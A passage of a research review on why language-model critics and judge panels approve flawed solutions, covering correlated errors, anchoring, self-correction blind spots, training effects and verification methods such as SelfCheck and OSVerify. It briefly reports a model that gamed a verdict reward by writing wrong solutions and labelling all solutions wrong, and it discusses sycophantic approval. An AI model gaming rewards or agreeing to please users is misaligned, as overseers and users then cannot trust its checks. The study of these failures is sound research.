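Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report the same tendency in newer models. Their judges chose the better of two responses, and the study estimated how many independent judges a panel was worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

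Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is equivalent to n independent judges when ρ is 0, and to a single judge when ρ is 1. Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The ten were five small open models with two prompts each. Using different models did not reliably make the errors less correlated. On one dataset, judges built on the same model had errors no more alike than those built on different models.

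The correlation between errors was even higher, at 0.56, among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the comparisons, but because of this correlation the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers the question correctly is marked wrong, so the judges appear to share an error. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and each judge has a true error rate of 5%, with independent errors. The judges would then score about 92%, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random label noise hardly changed their estimate for the open models, but those models were wrong on more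 than a third of the questions, so a few bad labels matter much less for them than for more accurate judges.

A panel equivalent to more independent judges isn't always more accurate. Adding five open models to six frontier models doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges and raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

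### What a second approval adds

Shared errors make a second approval less informative. The earlier formula for the worth of one approval extends to two critics with the same error rates. If their verdicts are independent for any given wrong or correct solution, then

P(correct | both approve) = p(1 − r)² / [p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)f²]

As before, r is the false rejection rate and f is the false acceptance rate. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and critics approve 95% of the correct ones and 71% of the wrong ones.

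If the two critics always reach the same verdict, the second critic changes nothing. Between independence and complete agreement, f² becomes f² + ρf(1 − f), where ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts on wrong solutions. The term for correct solutions changes in the same way.

| Relation between the critics | Correct solutions both approve | Wrong solutions both approve | Chance that an approved solution is correct |
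|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts always coincide | 665 | 213 | 76% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 648 | 182 | 78% |
| Independent | 632 | 151 | 81% |

Even an independent second critic adds only 5 percentage points here, because both critics are so lenient. Making a single critic less lenient, as in the earlier calculation, would help far more.

The more checks are run, the riskier it is to assume they are independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes the case where some wrong answers are much more likely than others to pass a critic's check. The first checks remove the errors that are easy to catch. The wrong answers that remain are mostly the ones likely to pass, so each further approval is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than the one before.

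In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are correct, and critics approve all of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the verdicts are independent, an answer with five approvals has a 99.8% chance of being correct. If verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3, the chance is 95.3%. The share of answers with five approvals that are wrong is then about 20 times what a user who assumed independence would expect.

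If some errors fool every critic, no number of approvals can make it certain that a solution is correct. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct and 30% of the wrong ones contain an error that none of the critics can see. Out of 1,000 solutions, 90 wrong ones will pass every check, so even if all 700 correct ones pass too, at most 89% of the approved solutions will be correct. Han derives these results from a mathematical model and tests them on simulated data, so they show how correlated errors would affect the critics' reliability but don't measure how correlated real critics' errors are.

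Panels of language models fall well short of independent judgment. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. People often disagree about such sentences, though, so some of the gap may come from debatable labels.

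### Telling shared error from anchoring

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when the critic or the order of events changes.

| Situation | If anchoring is the cause | If shared error is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A different model reads the solution | It still tends to approve, because it sees the same text | It approves fewer wrong solutions, if its weaknesses differ |
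| The same model works on the problem before it sees the solution | It approves fewer wrong solutions | It makes the mistake again and approves |
| The critic reads an error that it wouldn't make itself | It may approve anyway | It rejects the solution |

Critics from other model families produce larger gains, which favors shared error as the explanation. Anchoring alone doesn't predict this, unless a model is anchored more strongly by its own writing style. But using a different model isn't a complete remedy under either explanation. Critics of web agents approved failed attempts by models from other families, and the strongest models make many of the same errors.

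Having the critic write its expectations before seeing the attempt removed more than a third of the wrong approvals on web tasks and about a fifth on medical images. A narrower test within MirageCheck found a small anchoring effect. False acceptance rose by 3 percentage points when the model could see the two competing answers while it examined the image. Without any answer in view, 79.0% of errors reappeared, which suggests that shared error was the larger problem for these models.

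Shared error can't explain every wrong approval. Jin and colleagues took 68 yes-or-no questions on which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted a proposed answer but given the opposite one when it answered alone. When they proposed the opposite answer instead, the model accepted that too in 63 cases. A mistaken belief about the image can't explain why it approved both "yes" and "no" in those cases. Models' tendency to miss errors only in their own work, mentioned earlier, is further evidence of this. Tsui (2025), whom Han cites, found that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of such errors.

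In mathematics, too, critics miss errors that they seem able to avoid. The models in the VAIR study solved nearly all of the problems but still approved many of the damaged solutions. Kong and colleagues found something similar with harder proofs. GPT-5.5 failed to prove 94 of the benchmark's statements. Errors in reasoning caused only 26 of those failures, fewer than misguided strategies did. Yet two thirds of the invalid proofs that it approved as a critic were invalid because of errors in reasoning.

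The two figures come from different sets of proofs, so the error rates aren't comparable. A model can also avoid a mistake by choosing another route, yet be unable to recognize that mistake in someone else's argument. But if GPT-5.5 missed only the kinds of error it makes itself, its failures as a critic should have looked more like its failures as a prover.

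## Does training teach models to confirm instead of check?

Models acting as critics miss some errors that they seem able to avoid when solving problems themselves. Training may have made them able to find errors but not likely to check for them. Their training text may contain few examples of someone noticing and fixing a mistake. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, may reward correct answers even when the checks behind them were unsound. Models may also have learned to agree with whatever a user shows them.

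### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer was 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but ended its turn without a correction when the 3 was in its own reply.

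Tsui measures this difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply instead of a user's message. A model that reaches the right answer after 80% of errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, which isn't the share of errors it missed. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

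Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The models could already correct these errors in a user's message, and "Wait" doesn't indicate where the error is or how to fix it. Tsui therefore concludes that the ability to correct was present but not triggered.

The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own reply. The last column gives the results for either a related reasoning model or the same model in its reasoning mode.

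| Model | Without reasoning | With "Wait" added | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought, had the blind spot only when answering without one. The blind spot therefore doesn't explain why the reasoning models of 2026 approve bad steps.

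In ordinary text, "Wait" often comes before a correction, so adding it hints that something is wrong. The models could find an error after that hint. But because every problem in the benchmark contains an error, the result doesn't show whether they can tell when a hint is needed, or how often "Wait" would make them abandon a right answer.

A critic also starts in the easier of Tsui's two conditions, because the solution is in its input and not in its own reply. A critic that echoes a solution is failing where these models did comparatively well. The blind spot may matter more once the critic has written that step 2 is correct, because that approval is now part of its own output and the critic may be less likely to revise it.

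Moving an error into the user's message also helped much less when the model had made the error itself. Tsui collected mistakes that models had left uncorrected in their own work and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. The rest may be errors the models couldn't recognize wherever they appeared, which would fit the shared-error explanation.

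The cause of the blind spot is still unclear. In Tsui's design, the model starts a new reply after a user's error but continues an old one after its own, so the blind spot could depend on who wrote the error or where it appears. When Tsui changed the activations in two small models to resemble those produced by a user's error, the models corrected more of their own errors. "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it must work differently. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) instead attributes the blind spot to how an error spreads through attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones.

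### Too few examples of correction

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training text. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so a model sees few answers that go wrong and recover. To test this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "However" in public training sets. In five sets for ordinary chat models, the typical example contained none. In two large sets of reasoning-model output, the typical example contained 30 and 170. (Reasoning examples are also much longer, which accounts for some of the difference.)

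Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets, and the model's blind spot fell by 76.0%. On grade-school math, its accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from less than 3% to 36%. More than 98% of the examples were not about math, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting errors rather than more math.

This is good evidence that training text affects whether a model corrects planted errors, but the finding may not hold for natural errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step.

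The models learned to recognize planted errors but often missed natural ones, meaning errors made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognized 94% of the planted errors but 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it recognized 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

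The planted errors were realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues' error generator could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. The difference seems to lie in where the errors occur. A model usually wouldn't have made the planted error at that step itself, so redoing the step exposes it. But when a model redoes a step it got wrong on its own, it may make the same mistake again.

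Training on more examples of successful correction didn't help in another experiment either. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained two models on solutions to about 6,000 problems and varied the share of solutions in which a wrong answer was later corrected. Whether that share was 0% or 100%, the models replaced a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time.

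A lack of examples can therefore explain why some models don't start correcting themselves, but adding examples doesn't reliably teach them to find their own mistakes. These studies also cover only models correcting their own work. They don't measure how often training text shows a reader examining someone else's argument, which is closer to what a critic does.

### What models do after their first answer

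Reasoning models write many checks. Kang and colleagues studied eight models on five sets of math problems, with 3,427 solutions from each model. They used another model to find every place where a solution stated an answer, and called the text between one answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of the reflections kept the same answer or replaced a right answer with an equivalent one. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

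Most first answers were right, and a good check should confirm a right answer, so these percentages don't show that the checks were poor. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the models corrected. Kang and colleagues show only in a chart how many confirmations kept a wrong answer, but they report the accuracy of first and final answers. The last column below is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

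| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired, on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |

For all eight models, the figure was between 7% and 19%. This is much better than 2%, but most wrong first answers still led to wrong final ones. Some of those failures were probably unavoidable, because wrong answers are most common on problems that the model can't solve. The study also doesn't count errors that a model fixed before stating its first answer. That may be why its results look worse than Tsui's, where reasoning models often recovered from errors mid-solution.

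The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although checking would be more useful on the hard ones. Many of these reflections are redundant. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a common kind that affirms earlier work, often after steps that were already correct. They blocked the word "wait" wherever a model had given it a low probability. This shortened the outputs of five reasoning models by 8% to 19%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

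One of their illustrations, however, shows a model confirming a wrong answer. The problem asks how many ways 3 different math books and 5 different English books can stand on a shelf if each subject must stay together. The model calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds, "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is right, but the factor of 6 counts the places where a block of math books could stand among five separate English books. The English books must also form a block, so the two blocks have only two possible orders, and the answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. The model confirmed its calculation without checking that it kept both subjects together.

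Reflection can also fail after a model is told that its answer is wrong. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions for a psychological test without copying existing ones. When a question failed, they told the model to explain the failure, write advice for itself and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% had the same kind of fault as the first.

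The 85% is less bad than it sounds, because a few kinds of fault were so common that chance alone would have produced about 75%. But trying again without a written reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection, and reasoning models improved no more than the others. The models had been told which questions they failed, so the study shows a weakness in using a diagnosis more than in finding an error.

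### Does rewarding right answers weaken checking?

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for math, a model writes several solutions and a program compares each final answer with a reference. Training then makes everything in the successful solutions more likely, including any checks they contain. If the model writes "let me verify" and only repeats its last calculation, it gets the same reward as it would for a real test, as long as the final answer is right.

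Outcome rewards should still favor real checks to some extent, because a check that corrects a wrong answer earns a reward that an empty check would not. Tsui argues that this is how reasoning models learned to correct themselves. But the incentive is weak if checks seldom change the answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 percentage points, while the gain from later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3.

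*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found a related problem. Rewarding final answers did not ensure that a model's written reasoning affected its answer, or that another model could work out the answer from that reasoning. Adding rewards for these two properties improved both without reducing accuracy.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well models judge solutions, which the evidence above does not show. For each of three sizes of Qwen2.5, they trained one copy to solve math problems and another to judge whether its own solutions were correct. All the copies then judged solutions written by a different model. The table shows how many of their verdicts were right.

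| Model size | Before this training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to solve problems had no consistent effect on how well they judged solutions. It had no effect on the smallest model's judging, made the middle one worse and helped the largest almost as much as training to judge did. Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving doesn't make models better at checking, which fits the results for the two smaller models but not the largest. The scores also combine wrong approvals with wrong rejections, so they don't show whether training to solve made any model more likely to confirm solutions.

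*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested more kinds of training, using reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen3 model on one of five areas (math, coding, science, instruction following or tool use) or on all five together. Each resulting model judged its own solutions with the full reasoning in view. The average judging score across four benchmarks was 83.3 before reinforcement learning, 77.0 after training on math alone and 58.1 after training on all five areas.

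These drops look like strong evidence that rewarding answers damages checking, and the paper interprets the last one that way. It also suggests that critics did poorly on instruction-following because they approved the plan in the reasoning, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and missed that the output broke the rule, which would be a clear case of echoing.

But the scores don't fit that explanation if they measure the share of right verdicts, as they appear to. The model trained on everything followed the instructions correctly in 93.5% of cases, so it would have scored 93.5 by approving every answer. It scored 27.5, so it must have rejected most of its correct answers or failed to give a usable verdict on them, instead of confirming them.

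Training on tool use raised the average judging score to 91.1. On competition math, that model's judging score rose from 91.8 to 95.3, although it solved only slightly more problems (57.6%, up from 56.0%). The paper suggests the model learned to monitor its work because it had to take into account the results that tools kept returning. This training also used automatic rewards, so rewarding results doesn't necessarily weaken checking. It may matter more whether the task gives the model something to check against.

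Learning to solve problems can even make a model a better critic. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained only to critique with models trained to do both. Adding solving raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of correct verdicts from 73.8% to 78.6%, on a test where guessing would give 50%. The smaller models improved by two to three points.

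Rewarding verdicts has a similar weakness to rewarding answers. There are only two possible verdicts, so even a random one is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique came before it. Yang, Wang and colleagues found an extreme case when they rewarded a model only for judging its own new solutions. The model appeared to start writing wrong solutions and labelling every solution wrong, which earned the reward without any checking.

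Outcome rewards therefore do little to encourage real checking, but the experiments don't show that these rewards teach models to confirm. All the direct comparisons used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none reported how the false acceptance rate changed after training on problem solving.

### Agreement with the user

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their replies. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, a model may learn to agree with its users, a tendency called sycophancy. When asked to critique a solution, the model might then approve it because the user seems to believe it. This differs from anchoring, in which the solution itself influences the critique. If sycophancy is the cause, the model should approve the same solution more often when the user says "I think this is right" than when the user expresses doubt.

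Tsui's results count against a simple version of this explanation. The models corrected the user's errors much more readily than their own, but a model that mainly tended to agree with its user should have done the reverse. The test was mild, though, because the user only stated a wrong answer and didn't defend it.

Critics also approve bad work when the user has no obvious stake in it. In the VAIR study they graded a student's homework, and in the web-agent study they judged another program's actions. A tendency to agree with the user may add to wrong approvals in ordinary conversations, but wrong approvals can occur without it.

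A broader habit of accepting whatever the prompt proposes is harder to rule out. It would explain why Phi-4-Multimodal, in the study of medical images, accepted both "yes" and "no" as the answer to each of dozens of questions. Training on people's ratings could have caused this, but so could the wording of the questions or the model's difficulty in reading the images, and the study didn't vary the training.

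## Which procedures make a model test a step instead of retelling it?

Telling a model to check carefully is not enough. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) prompted GPT-3.5 to "carefully check whether the solution is correct step by step", and it still called most solutions correct. With right and wrong solutions weighted equally, its accuracy was 55.0%, barely better than guessing.

Other methods leave the model as it is but change what it sees and what it has to write. Some hide the step and have the model work it out again. Others show the model one claim at a time with its premises, have it look for errors and confirm them separately, or have a program do part of the check.

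### Working out the step without seeing it

Miao and colleagues' own method checks each step with four separate calls to a model. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the area inside the curve formed by the complex numbers z for which the real part of 1/z is 1/6. The solution writes z as x + yi and correctly reaches 6x = x² + y² in step 4. Step 5 completes the square incorrectly, giving (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4. The method checks step 5 as follows.

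1. The model reads the solution up to step 5 and describes in one sentence what that step is for, which is to rewrite the equation in the standard form of a circle.
2. It picks out the earlier facts and steps that step 5 relies on. Here that is only step 4.
3. A new call receives this aim and step 4, but not step 5, and does the work again. It finds a circle with center (3, 0) and radius 3.
4. A last call compares the two versions and finds that they conflict.

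The results for all the steps then give a confidence score for the solution:

w = 2 / (1 + e^(c + 0.3u))

Here c is the number of steps that the new version contradicts, and u is the number for which the comparison is inconclusive. A solution with neither scores 1, and a single contradiction lowers the score to 0.54.

Miao and colleagues compared simpler versions on 100 multiple-choice math questions, using GPT-3.5 throughout.

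| What the critic does | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| Judges the whole solution | 55.0% |
| Judges each step with everything before it in view | 57.2% |
| Judges each step with only the premises it relies on | 63.1% |
| Works out each step from those premises, then compares | 66.7% |

Picking out the premises helped more than hiding the step, although with 100 questions the smaller differences could be chance.

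Hiding the step weakens anchoring but doesn't remove it, because the model that describes the step's aim has read the step. In the earlier shop discount example, the aim "apply the 20% discount" lets the model find the correct discount of 24, while "subtract 20 from 120" makes it repeat the mistake. Miao and colleagues ask for a brief description partly to limit this influence. A mistaken plan can also survive, since the new version follows it too.

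When the same model redoes the work, it can still repeat its original errors. A different model may help, but it has to be good enough. When the scores weighted a vote between two GPT-4 answers, checks by GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on grade-school problems by 1.0 percentage point, while GPT-4's own checks lowered it by 0.2 points. On competition problems, GPT-4 was the better checker, raising accuracy by 3.4 points compared with 1.0 for GPT-3.5.

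The method requires at least four calls per step, or at least 40 for a ten-step solution. Its results are also unclear for steps that could validly take several forms, such as simplifying an equation.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) applies a similar idea to factual claims. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them and revises the draft. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate call that doesn't include the draft. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model is asked where she was born, answers Chicago, and removes her from the list.

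On short biographies, the model's factual accuracy score was 55.9 without checking and 60.8 when it answered questions checking its draft with the draft in view. Hiding the draft raised the score to 63.7. Adding a model call that explicitly compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4, a larger gain than from hiding the draft.

The form of the question also matters. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim posed as a yes-or-no question, whether or not it was true. An open question, such as where someone was born, doesn't reveal the draft's answer.

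Asking the model about each fact separately, without showing it the draft, corrects mistakes in the draft when the model can get the fact right on its own. In one test, only about 17% of the names in the model's lists were right, yet it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. This method prevents anchoring on the draft, but it takes one call per question and can't correct an error that the model repeats when asked separately. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested it only on facts, not on steps of reasoning.

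*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) addresses false beliefs by having the model answer the questions from retrieved documents. But the model also writes its draft from those documents, and it fetches more only when its confidence in an answer is low, so a misleading document could affect both the draft and the check.

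Some newer systems for mathematics show the checking model only the solver's answer, without the working. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) includes a "blind re-derive" vote, in which a model solves the problem from scratch and compares its result with the claimed answer. The verifier in *ODSA* (2026) must first try to refute the answer, and may solve the problem to confirm it only if every attempt at refutation fails.

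These checks need far fewer calls than checking each step, and the model can't be anchored by the solver's argument because it never sees it. But they test only the answer, so they would pass VAIR's damaged solutions and are of little use for proofs. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* adds a second vote by a critic that reads the steps and stops at the first error. That critic sees the full argument, and its output format (quote the step, then write "Correct/Incorrect because...") means it could repeat the solver's reasoning without testing it.

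### Checking each claim against its premises

A long proof often uses a result many lines after establishing it, and the critic may not notice if the result has changed in between. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof, still in ordinary language, as a series of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument from one to the other. A critic then receives one module at a time, along with the statements of any other modules that module uses, which it assumes are true. A final call collects the objections, sets aside trivial ones and gives the verdict.

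One proof for a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The rewritten proof lists the earlier result among the lemma's premises, so the critic only has to compare that result with how the lemma uses it.

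Barkallah and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 mini on the competition problems in *Hard2Verify*. They ran the method and an ordinary critic eight times each and counted an objection if any run raised it. Both caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but the method made 28% fewer false objections per proof.

The modular check also caught more errors than the ordinary critic in research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. The modular check found more of these known errors, but both methods missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs. On 16 AI-written proofs with 24 errors that experts had described, a single run of the modular check with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the ordinary critic, a difference of about three errors. The share of objections that matched a known error was almost the same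 (77% and 76%).

A critic that read the whole rewritten proof in one call also did better than one that read the original, so stating the premises explicitly seems to help even when the claims aren't isolated. Judging the original steps one by one, without rewriting them, did worse than the full method.

One likely reason is that *Hard2Verify* counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, while a critic that sees the step alone may find nothing wrong with it. Isolation can also remove context the critic needs. The annotation guide by Pandit and colleagues describes a proof that settles one case and then asserts that a second follows "by a similar argument". An annotator has to confirm that the first argument's assumptions also hold in the second case, which a critic can't do if it sees only the conclusion of the first case.

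Rewriting the proof can also hide errors. The model reads the whole proof to rewrite it and may fill a gap or correct a slip, as critics in the VAIR study did when they supplied derivations the student had not given. Barkallah and colleagues include an optional loop that compares the new version with the original and repairs differences, but a model also does this comparison.

Isolation therefore reduces the influence of the surrounding argument, but it doesn't reduce errors that the critic and the solver share. The critic also still reads the argument for the claim it is checking. Each run takes one call to rewrite the proof, one for each module, and one to combine the results. The calls for individual modules stay short even when the proof is long.

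### Making the critic expand the step

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) requires the critic not only to judge each step but also to write a more detailed derivation that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. The critic must also list everything the derivation uses: statements from the proof, routine background, and outside theorems, each with a proof or a precise source.

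If the critic can't complete the derivation, the step stays unresolved. It may call the step flawed only if it can name a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and a further investigation must confirm the flaw. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or if five attempts in a row make no progress.

A paraphrase doesn't meet these requirements, so the procedure makes plain echoing difficult. It may still allow retracing, because the critic has to follow the proof's route. Requiring a source for each outside theorem partly protects against shared error, but the same model decides whether the source applies.

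Sun tested the procedure on 21 AI-written proofs of research problems, 10 of which were invalid. The table shows averages over three runs with GPT-5.4 or its Codex version.

| What the critic does | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the whole proof (GPT-5.4) | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Judges it sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Expands each step from listed premises | 10 | 8 |

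Expanding the steps caught every invalid proof, but it judged the same number of proofs correctly as going sentence by sentence. It made one fewer wrong approval and one more wrong rejection, a difference too small to show that either method is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that the model's training data included online discussions of these public problems.

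The three valid proofs that the procedure rejected all relied on unstated conventions. Two inverted matrix entries that could be zero under the stated definition but that specialists assume are positive. The third needed a group to be linear, which experts in that field take for granted. The procedure is therefore hard to apply where readers are expected to supply such assumptions. It also takes a lot of computation, since each step can require several rounds of writing and searching for sources.

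*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) uses a second check to separate some omissions from real errors. It translates the steps of a derivation into formal logic and tests whether each conclusion follows from the premises the author cited. If a conclusion doesn't follow, the paper repeats the test with all the problem's premises, because the author may only have left out a citation. This wouldn't help with Sun's three proofs, where the missing assumption was a convention that the problem didn't state either.

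*Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, goes further toward discriminating tests. Its verifier sees one claim and the claims it depends on. The verifier restates the claim, checks whether the others support it, and then uses its own computing tools to try to derive it another way or test it on special and boundary cases. Setting θ to 0 in the earlier cosine problem is a special-case test, and it can expose even a shared error.

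### Finding an error and confirming it

A critic that judges a whole solution has to search for errors and decide whether each one matters, usually in the same text. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) separate these jobs with a method called OSVerify. They expect it to be easier to judge a specific accusation than to find the error.

The method has a model split the solution into two consecutive parts, then split each part again. The splitting stops at a chosen depth or when a part is too small to divide. A depth of two gives at most seven pieces, counting the full solution and the first two parts. For each piece, a proposer receives the problem, the full solution and the piece to focus on, and lists any errors that might invalidate the solution.

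A validator then receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error, which it classifies as not a real error, minor or substantial. In the shop example, the proposer might flag step 2 for taking 20% of the wrong price and for giving no currency. The validator can calculate that 20% of 120 is 24 and label the first error substantial. It would probably label the second minor.

The validator judges each proposed error 16 times. If p(e) is the share of those judgements that call error e substantial, the solution's score is

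s = max p(e)

where the maximum is over all the proposed errors. The method rejects the solution if s reaches a threshold t, and gives a score of 0 to a solution with no proposed errors. One well-supported error is therefore enough for rejection, while many doubtful ones are not.

The user chooses t to keep the false rejection rate below a limit such as 5%. Nie and colleagues have in mind research problems where valid solutions are rare and losing one is costly. Experts would read everything that the method approves, so what matters is how many solutions they must read for each valid one:

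solutions read per valid one = 1 + (1 − p)f / [p(1 − r)]

As before, p is the share of solutions that are valid, f is the false acceptance rate, and r is the false rejection rate. This formula is the inverse of the earlier one for the worth of an approval.

Nie and colleagues tested their main idea on research-level proofs, using the open model gpt-oss-120b. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. AUROC was 0.68 when the model judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors. However, the two figures cover different items, and the second measures only how well the model judges errors that have already been proposed, not how well it finds them.

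The complete method's results include that difficulty. The table shows false acceptance rates with the false rejection rate held to 5%. In the voting baseline, gpt-oss-120b judged each whole solution 16 times.

| Solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| *Hard2Verify* | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| Research problems (First Proof) | 64% | 42% | 38% |

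With OSVerify, experts would have had on average 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than with voting, or 57% fewer after Nie and colleagues trained the validator with reinforcement learning. If one solution in ten were valid, then at the Putnam rates experts would read about 6.8 solutions for each valid one with voting, 3.8 with OSVerify and 2.0 with the trained validator.

The benefit depends on the model. With GPT-5 mini, the untrained method reduced the number of invalid solutions by about 35% on average, but by only 16% on *Hard2Verify*, where voting already worked well. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for both methods using the same solutions they reported results on. Someone with new problems would have to estimate the threshold from other solutions known to be valid, and might not get such good rates.

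On *Hard2Verify*, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution, spread over roughly 23 calls to split the solution, six to propose errors and 54 judgements of the three or four errors proposed. But the extra computing doesn't explain the improvement. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, voting approved 59% of the invalid solutions, while OSVerify approved 14%. Adding more votes on the whole solution soon stopped helping.

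OSVerify removes neither anchoring nor shared error. The proposer and validator both see the full solution, because Nie and colleagues worry that an isolated piece would lead to false objections. In the benchmark tests, both also started from the same model. The method may work partly because it changes what the model has to agree with. A model inclined to accept whatever it is shown will tend to approve a solution, but when it has to judge an accusation, the same inclination favors rejection. (MirageCheck also turns a vague doubt into a specific question, but hides the competing answers while the model looks for evidence.)

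Shared error matters most when the proposer searches for errors, because the validator can't confirm a real error that the proposer never names. On *Hard2Verify*, the untrained validator had already reached this limit, so nearly all of the remaining 15% of wrong approvals came from substantial errors that the proposer had missed.

A different way of searching for errors can therefore help. Nie and colleagues used Barkallah and colleagues' modular check to propose errors and their own validator to confirm them. At a 5% false rejection rate on *Hard2Verify*, this combination approved 5.6% of the invalid solutions, compared with 10.4% for voting with the modular check. Checking claims in isolation seems to expose errors that a reader of the whole solution misses, while the validator, which has the full context, can filter out objections caused by the isolation.

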